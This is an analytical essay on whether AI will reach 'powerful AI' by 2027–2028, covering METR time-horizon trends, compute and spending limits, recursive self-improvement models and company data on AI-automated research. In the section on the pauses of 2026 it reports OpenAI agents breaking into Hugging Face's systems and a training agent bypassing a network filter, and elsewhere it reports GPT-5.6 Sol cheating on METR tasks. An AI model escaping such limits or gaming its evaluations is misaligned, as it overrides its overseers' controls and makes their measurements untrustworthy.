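From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled about eight times in three years, or once every four and a half months. METR's own estimate of the doubling time is about seven months if the series starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, in "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" (May 2026), calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. Four months is probably the best single estimate of the doubling time.

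The ECI supports it. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI calculates 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the index, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At these rates, the horizon doubles every 3.7 to 4.3 months. The rule comes from the models that METR tested, so this confirmation is not fully independent. But the ECI continues to September 2026, six months after METR's last horizon in the table, and shows no slowdown.

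METR's estimates of the doubling time have held up well under reanalysis, but its time horizons for individual models are less reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the long tasks are harder than their completion times indicate, and the doubling time could change too.

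*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) identifies a different distortion. It refits the data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, and finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The growth of 2023 and 2024 may have been partly an illusion, since models were then crossing this easier range. But this does not explain the faster growth since then. Horizons took nearly two years to rise from 3.5 minutes to an hour, and then only thirteen months to rise from an hour to 16 hours, where progress should have been harder.

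Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that AI capability has no scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warmth. Without such a scale, one cannot say whether progress is exponential or slowing, and a straight line on a chart may reflect the choice of axis. Human working time at least has a meaning outside the chart, and forecasting only when AI will do month-long tasks does not require equal steps. But the objection matters when someone treats a large number of hours as a high level of intelligence.

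In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence. The new tests include far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Smooth growth is therefore well established for work that a computer can check, but much less so for other work.

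### From 16 hours to a month and a year

A working year has about 2,000 hours and a working month about 167. From the 16 hours of Mythos Preview, a month is a factor of 10.4 away, or 3.4 doublings, and a year is a factor of 125 away, or 7 doublings. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested the model, gives these dates:

| Task length at 50% success | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
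|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 10 months: January 2027 | 14 months: May 2027 | 24 months: March 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 20 months: November 2027 | 28 months: July 2028 | 49 months: April 2030 |

An error in the starting point matters little. If the true horizon in March was 8 hours, each date moves back by one doubling time, which is three to seven months. An error in the doubling time matters much more because it adds up with every doubling, and the three estimates of when the horizon will reach a working year span more than two years.

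All the dates for month-long tasks fall within Amodei's window, as do two of the three dates for year-long tasks. In "When AI builds itself" (June 2026), Anthropic similarly expects that if the trend holds, AI in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks.

Growth since March may have been slower than this. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. A horizon of 16 hours in March would have grown by November to about 35 hours if it doubled every seven months, 64 hours if it doubled every four months, and more than 100 hours if it doubled every 89 days. If Todd's estimate refers to 50% success, it fits the slowest of these rates. But he converted it from an index, so it is weaker evidence than a test.

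### Whether the growth can continue

Benchmark scores rise only linearly with the logarithm of the resources used for training, so steady progress requires companies to increase those resources exponentially, unless better methods or AI's help with research compensate for slower growth.

So far, the money needed has been available. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2026, 77% more than the year before ("Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026...", Tom's Hardware, 2026). Nvidia, which sells most of the specialised chips, more than doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion ("Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates", Fortune, August 2026). AI companies are also earning more of the money themselves. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last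 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covered.

Data centres take so long to build that much of the capacity for 2027 must already be under construction, which is the best reason to expect the trend to last that long. METR also saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next twelve months when it examined Anthropic's internal data this autumn. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its mind about these limits several times during the work and was not confident in its conclusion. Outsiders cannot check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment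 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Such growth becomes harder to sustain after 2027. If the industry's yearly additions of computing capacity kept tripling from the 10 to 15 gigawatts Amodei gives for 2026, they would reach 90 to 135 gigawatts in 2028 and 270 to 405 in 2029. All the power stations in the United States produce just under 500 gigawatts on average. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 0.95 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026". The additions of 2028 alone would equal about 95 to 140 sites of that size.

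Money sets a similar limit. If the four companies' spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would reach $2.3 trillion in 2028, about 7% of US GDP. That is conceivable if AI revenue keeps multiplying. If spending tripled each year instead, it would reach $6.5 trillion, which is much harder to imagine. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) answers the more alarming forecasts by pointing out that recent gains came with huge infusions of money and computing power, which nobody can be certain will continue.

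If inputs grew by 77% a year from January 2027 instead of tripling, and progress depended only on inputs, the length of tasks AI can do would double about every eight months instead of every four. The date when AI reaches month-long tasks would slip only from May to August 2027. The date for year-long tasks would slip from July 2028 to around the end of 2029, outside Amodei's window.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. One argument for a slowdown, summarized in *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, is that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

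Suppose, for illustration, that reinforcement learning gets 1% of a training budget that triples every year. If the company raises the share to 10% in one year, compute for reinforcement learning grows thirtyfold. Once the share reaches 50%, it can at most double, and after that compute for reinforcement learning grows only as fast as the budget, threefold a year. Since each tripling of compute brings the same gain, a threefold increase yields only about a third of the gain from a thirtyfold one. The fast growth since 2024 would then be partly a one-time effect of moving money to a neglected method.

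This is a good argument for an eventual slowdown, but it is hard to tell when that would come because companies rarely publish how they divide their budgets. The ECI's growth had not slowed by September 2026. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* forecasts a slower pace but still gives a median of three years to AGI.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies can also slow down by choice, as some did in the second half of 2026. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August (OpenAI, September 2026, "Path to Astra"). Anthropic paused some riskier training environments for several weeks (Anthropic, August 2026, "Improving our alignment and security efforts").

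In September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced that it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" (Press Trust of India, September 2026). It also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (Reuters, September 2026).

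By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so its customers waited only weeks longer for a new flagship model. How much the pause slowed research is harder to judge, since much of that model's training may have come before it. If horizons double every four months, a two-month pause at one company amounts to half a doubling, which is less than the uncertainty in any single horizon estimate.

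A coordinated slowdown would have a much larger effect. Amodei hoped it would gain a year or two, and Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that pacing or a pause would lengthen timelines. To coordinate, companies would need a shared measure of speed. OpenAI has proposed the perplexity of its base models, according to Mowshowitz's weekly round-up. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after pre-training, so it would be a poor measure of gains from reinforcement learning. By early December 2026 the companies had shown that they would stop for an incident, but they had not shown that they would stay slow for a year.

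### Whether a long horizon amounts to powerful AI

The 80% horizon is more relevant to real work than the 50% horizon, because an employee who fails at half of all assignments is not much use. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to Naam. A working month is 5.4 doublings longer. The trend would reach that in January 2028 at four months per doubling, or in spring 2029 at seven.

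METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so requiring more reliability delays the date without changing the direction of the trend. The gap between the two horizons may also be smaller than it looks. In a review of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) found that a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. Other reasonable curves reduce recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both corrections applied in full to Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon would be a little over three times its 80% horizon, instead of ten times. Many professions expect at least 99% reliability on routine work, but nobody knows the horizon at that level, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure it.

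The test set also contains few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the set, lowers the model's estimate by 40%. Extrapolating to a working month means going to ten times the 16-hour limit, and extrapolating to a working year means going to more than a hundred times that limit. The longer tasks in the November update should help, but researchers cannot easily test year-long tasks when the leading models change every few months.

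Cheating has made the measurements still less certain. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated. METR considered none of these figures robust. The lowest puts Sol slightly behind Opus 4.6, released in February, while the highest exceeds a working month. The range covers 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the four-month rate. An employer wants the task done, so a model that cheats whenever it can is a poor match for the good employee in Amodei's definition, whatever its horizon. This holds even if a model clever enough to deceive the scoring program is arguably clever enough to do the task.

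The most damaging objection is that test tasks are tidier than real ones, which METR acknowledges. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. The people who set the human times had no more background than a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

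Using data from inside AI companies, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than it appears to, since it equals about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the chart predicts.

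OpenAI's own figures suggest that he is right about 80% success but not about 50%. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October. It doubled every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's tests. On the same curves, the 80% horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes to 16.

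These are rough calculations from two ranges of task length, and the 80% horizon lies well outside both. Still, the contrast has a plausible explanation. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that run finished models. If agents fail at some kinds of work almost regardless of the task's length, their average success rate can pass 50% but stay below 80%. OpenAI also warns, iXBT reports, that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If they moved on to harder tasks, AI progressed faster than these figures indicate.

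METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Amodei's definition covers everything a remote worker does, so when AI meets it depends on the fields where AI is weakest, and software is one of its strongest. A field where horizons are a hundred times shorter than in software is 6.6 doublings behind, which is more than two years if horizons double every four months.

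Even a time horizon of a working year in every field would not by itself satisfy the definition. Task lengths are based on how long skilled professionals take, and most of those professionals could not do a Nobel laureate's work in any amount of time. But models have already solved open problems in mathematics that almost no professional could solve, while they still fail at research tasks that take an engineer an afternoon. Laureate-level ability in some fields may therefore arrive well before the time horizon reaches a month, and the dependable remote worker may arrive well after that.

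## Does AI speed up its own development?

Extending a trend to 2027 or 2028 assumes that AI research keeps its present pace. Amodei expects it to speed up, because AI systems now do some of the work of writing code, running experiments and analysing results. This lets a laboratory do more research each month and find better training methods, which produce a more capable model from the same hardware. That model then does a larger share of the next round of research, or does it better. Each improvement comes sooner than the last if this feedback is strong enough, but otherwise the boost to research fades.

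AI speeding up its own development is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term for different things. In a 2026 note, two researchers at METR point out that some writers mean any feedback from AI to AI research, while others mean growth that is fully autonomous or keeps accelerating. Some feedback clearly exists already, but full autonomy does not, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes it as possible but not inevitable. The forecast depends on how large the speed-up is and whether it leads to further speed-ups.

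### When the gains compound

Research tends to get harder as a field advances, because people find the easy improvements first. Improvements in AI compound only if better AI adds research capacity faster than research gets harder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses this condition with elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

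Let A be algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much compute to reach a given level of ability. Suppose A rises by 1% while the number of human researchers and the amount of hardware stay constant. If the monthly gain in A then rises by more than 1%, A's percentage growth rate increases over time, which the economists call self-sustaining acceleration. If the gain rises by less than 1%, the growth rate falls, and if it rises by exactly 1%, A grows exponentially at a constant rate.

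Suppose efficiency takes twelve months to double, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The next three take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months, and the total never exceeds 60 months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, this means efficiency would become infinite within five years, so some physical limit would have to slow progress first. If each doubling takes 20% longer instead, the fourth takes almost 21 months. A fairly small difference in the strength of the feedback therefore determines whether progress speeds up or fades.

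Without AI researchers, the condition generally fails. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found elasticities well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms reach the same result. AI adds another route: better algorithms make a more capable model, which finds better algorithms. The condition then becomes

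direct effect of A + (effect of capability on research × effect of A on capability) > 1

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that using AI to improve AI could speed up progress enough to overcome diminishing returns. Their argument assumes that AI research is already automated. In 2026 people still did part of that research, which limited the speed-up.

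### The limit on partial automation

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the size of this limit. Let p be the share of the work that AI accelerates and s the factor by which it does so. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) + p / s, so

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast, the total time falls to 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of what it was, an overall speed-up of about 3.6. Even infinitely fast AI would raise the speed-up only to 5, because the other 20% of the work would take as long as before.

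| Share of work accelerated | 2 times as fast | 4 times | 10 times | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 20 |

To double its pace, a laboratory has to do the same work in half the time. This is impossible if half or more of the work still takes as long as before, so AI must speed up more than half of it.

The share p refers to working time before AI arrived. A model that writes 80% of the code does less than 80% of the work, because engineers also decide what to build, check the result and wait for training runs. At Anthropic, human review has become a bottleneck because Claude is writing more and more code.

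The law also assumes that the list of tasks stays the same, but people do more of a task when it becomes easier. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise, so counting it as four years saved would exaggerate the gain.

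### Experiments and scarce compute

Faster coding does not help a researcher who is waiting for an experiment to finish. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other preliminary training. If AI supplied a hundred times as many researchers, they would compete for the same chips.

How much this matters depends on whether careful thinking can replace experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard formula from economics, in which research labour L and compute K together determine the pace of progress Y. If both have equal weight, it is

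Y = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, extra labour with a fixed amount of compute pushes the pace towards a ceiling. In Forethought's example ρ is −0.2 and the ceiling is about 32 times the original pace. The formula gives much lower ceilings for lower values of ρ:

| Research labour, with compute unchanged | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 |
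|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times as much | 10.4 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 32 | 4 | 2 |

Nobody knows which column is closest to the truth. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive. A low ceiling on the speed-up would rule out an explosion but could still bring dates forward considerably, since even a fourfold pace fits four years of progress into one.

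Hardware may also limit how much good algorithms can achieve. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case they consider, better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough compute to use them, so capability would stagnate on fixed hardware however much research AI did. But researchers may have developed methods for large runs because compute was growing, and they might find different ones if compute stopped growing.

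Another limit is coordination, because a laboratory has to divide a project among its researchers and combine their results. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that this could become the bottleneck if the number of AI researchers grows very quickly. Extra copies of the AI researchers would then add little until the methods for organising them improved.

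Better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips, which eases the shortage of compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one in which AI improves algorithms. Because data centres take a long time to build, most of its effect would come late in Amodei's forecast window or after it.

### What the companies report

Most of the published data come from Anthropic. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

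In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

In February 2026, Amodei himself gave a much lower estimate of the speed-up, 15 to 20%. Under Amdahl's law, this could still fit with the poll. If AI made some work four times as fast and left everything else unchanged, an overall gain of 15 to 20% would mean that this work was about 17 to 22% of the total. That is plausible if progress also depends heavily on experiments and chips. Timing may also explain part of the gap, since Amodei gave his estimate a month before the poll, which asked about a newer model.

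Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the company's R&D Automation Index in September 2026. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI at AL3 does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

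Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic had its own models assign these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. If the models overrate their own contribution, the figures would be too high, though this could hardly explain the whole rise.

The index does not give a speed-up, but Amdahl's law allows a rough estimate. If Claude did the 26% of work it leads instantly and nothing else changed, Anthropic would work 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also collaborates on roughly another 64%. Suppose the work it leads goes ten times as fast and the remaining tenth is unchanged. The overall speed-up is then 1.8 if collaboration makes the 64% go 1.5 times as fast, and 2.2 if it makes the 64% go twice as fast. Whether Anthropic has doubled its pace therefore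 depends largely on how much collaboration helps, which the index does not measure. These calculations treat the index's percentages as shares of working time, and waiting for experiments would lower the results.

OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities.

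OpenAI also disclosed in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. The company could have used that compute for experiments, so it presumably finds the agents valuable. But it did not publish the starting share, and a 100-fold rise from 0.01% would reach only 1%.

### Running experiments and choosing them

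AI does best in research when someone has fixed the goal and a computer can score the result. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system, without changing what the code does. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading this as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends on how much the original code can be improved.

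A more ambitious test concerned an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how far a method raised the strong model's performance from the weak supervisor's level (0%) towards the level it reaches when trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and a method that fails at that size does little to speed up work on the next model.

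Anthropic has also tried to measure Claude's judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's suggestion with what the researcher did. It rated the suggestion better in 51% of cases for Opus 4.5 and in 64% for Mythos Preview, which was released about five months later.

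The researchers had made a mistake at each of these moments, so their choices were easy to beat. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Each set of cases favours one side, so the models' ability relative to the researchers probably lies somewhere in between. The improvement from 51% to 64% is easier to interpret, because all the models were tested on the same moments.

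Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's judgement still falls well short when it has to choose the goals itself. But the company argues that AI research rarely depends on brilliant ideas. Inventions such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. If this is right, AI can speed up its own development considerably before it acquires good research judgement.

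However, AI does not help equally with every kind of improvement. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests that agents do well where they can test ideas cheaply, for example by changing a model's prompts or the software around it. Pre-training is harder to improve because testing whether a change works in a large run is expensive. Some of the easier improvements also have a limit. A program that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. AI could therefore cause a spurt of progress that ends when the easier improvements run out.

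### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of how close AI development is to self-sustaining acceleration. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that a 1% rise in research effort eventually brings a 1% rise in efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and estimate that tripling efficiency raises the index by about 7 points.

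For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must add at least enough research effort for another tripling, or about 15% more effort per point. The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero. If AI has since made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they estimated in the poll, each point has added about 9%. At 15% per point, they would be about nine times as productive.

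The fourfold figure is probably too high, which strengthens the conclusion that the loop did not sustain itself over this period. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%. But the calculation spreads the gain evenly over the 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last ten points, each would have added 15%, which is right at the threshold.

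The estimate is also uncertain because the companies have not published what share of research spending goes to AI agents. Two of the economists, writing for METR, call the calibration very loose. They do not find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The other evidence from September also showed no runaway loop. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", Ramez Naam judged OpenAI's results on real research tasks to be flat. OpenAI's October figures support his view for tasks that its agents complete reliably, but not for tasks that they complete half the time.

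The ECI had risen steadily since 2024, without the acceleration that a strong feedback loop should eventually produce. Amodei said in September that progress had become much faster since the summer. If he was right, the change would appear in public tests only after the resulting models came out.

AI's help with its own development could bring the dates forward even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. With time horizons doubling every four months, AI would reach tasks that take a person a working year in July 2028, 19 months after December 2026. If the pace rose by a further 20%, the date would move to about April 2028, and if it doubled, to September 2027. These increases are on top of the measured trend, which already includes whatever help AI has given so far.

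The larger problem for Amodei's forecast is that the loop may accelerate the wrong abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms and are all the loop needs, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI could therefore become superb at optimising code and mathematics while improving slowly at the rest of a remote worker's job, but powerful AI must be good at both. Narrow progress might lead to broad progress, for instance if a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, but nobody yet knows how likely that is.

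### The warning of September 2026

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that governments should prepare for the loop to become very strong. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Those from the companies signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

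The group defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, and full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The group thinks the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks, though it calls the evidence preliminary. According to InfoCom, the group also accepts that limited hardware, incomplete automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. It therefore disagrees with more sceptical researchers mostly about how strong these limits are.

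Anthropic's figures call for caution about the comparison with millions of researchers. About 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. They already outnumbered the thousands of people in the whole field, yet the pace of progress had not clearly doubled. Either an agent was worth far less than a human researcher, or something else, such as compute, was limiting progress.

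The paper urges governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and to require reports on how much research AI does and how the companies divide their research spending. It also proposes a limit on how fast capabilities grow and the option to shut down dangerous experiments. The reports would supply much of the data missing from the economists' estimate, so they would be useful even if no explosion occurred.

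Narayanan and Kapoor object instead that even a strong feedback loop would not remove the bottlenecks outside the laboratory, where people and institutions have to put new methods to use. Anthropic accepts much of this. It writes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward, and that most people would still experience change at the speed of such bottlenecks. The objection therefore concerns only when AI's effects arrive.

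## Learning on the job and tasks that cannot be checked

Faster research mainly improves what a laboratory can measure, but the forecast depends on two abilities that are hard to measure. Powerful AI must do excellent work that no program can score. To do everything a remote worker does, it probably must also get better at a particular job over months, as people do. Critics doubt that current training methods can produce either ability.

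Amodei expects both to come largely from more of the same training. This follows from his 2017 hypothesis that results depend on a few inputs, such as compute and broad data, and very little on clever new methods. He still held this hypothesis, which he called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", when he spoke to Patel. None of the seven inputs on his list is a special method for judgement, memory or learning on the job.

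Amodei's best evidence is that language models generalized better when their training data became broader. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a fairly small collection of fiction, and getting better at fiction did little to improve its predictions of other text. GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of web pages and picked up skills it hadn't been specifically trained for. For example, when given a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning (RL) is broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

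### Why reinforcement learning needs a checker

In RL on a verifiable task, the model makes many attempts, a program marks each one, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model must therefore succeed occasionally before it can improve. If it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. If its chance on each attempt is one in a million, that falls to 0.1%, and the model usually learns nothing. Patel explains in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that this is why laboratories also pay experts to write worked examples in every field.

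The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes three conditions for this kind of practice from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The model must be able to start again and make many attempts, and an automatic process must be able to reward each attempt. Writing code that has to pass tests meets all three conditions.

Amodei's main technical doubt concerns tasks whose results cannot be readily checked, and his examples are hard to check for different reasons. Nobody can fly a Mars mission thousands of times to find out which plan works. A discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing method, takes slow laboratory work, and its value becomes clear only afterwards. A model can write any number of novels, but no program can reliably tell a great one from a competent one.

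Laboratories can get around part of this problem. A simulator can check a trajectory to Mars, though not whether the mission is worth flying. For answers that need judgement, experts can write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and a second model can use it to mark answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on medical questions, and it scored up to about 30% higher than one trained on a judge's overall mark. But the medical test also used rubrics, so the gain may partly reflect skill at satisfying rubrics.

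An automatic judge has to be extremely accurate when good answers are rare. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is good, and the judge passes it but also passes 1% of the bad ones. Out of every 1,000 attempts it will pass about eleven, ten of them bad, so training will mostly reinforce whatever led the judge to pass bad attempts. The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance projects was much less accurate than this. It passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did, so nearly two thirds or more of its passes were wrong. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, warns that verification might be harder than training the models.

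### Whether skill carries over to other work

Amodei told Patel he was almost sure that AI would master unverifiable tasks, because training on verifiable tasks already made it substantially better at unverifiable ones. He gave no measurements of this improvement.

Controlled experiments give him some support. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well at mathematics did not show the same gain in other fields. The researchers then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone in two ways. Imitating worked solutions often made it lose general abilities, while RL produced skills that carried over well. This suggests that the laboratories were right to choose RL, but the model was small, and many of the other tasks also had right answers,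 which makes them much closer to mathematics than writing a novel is.

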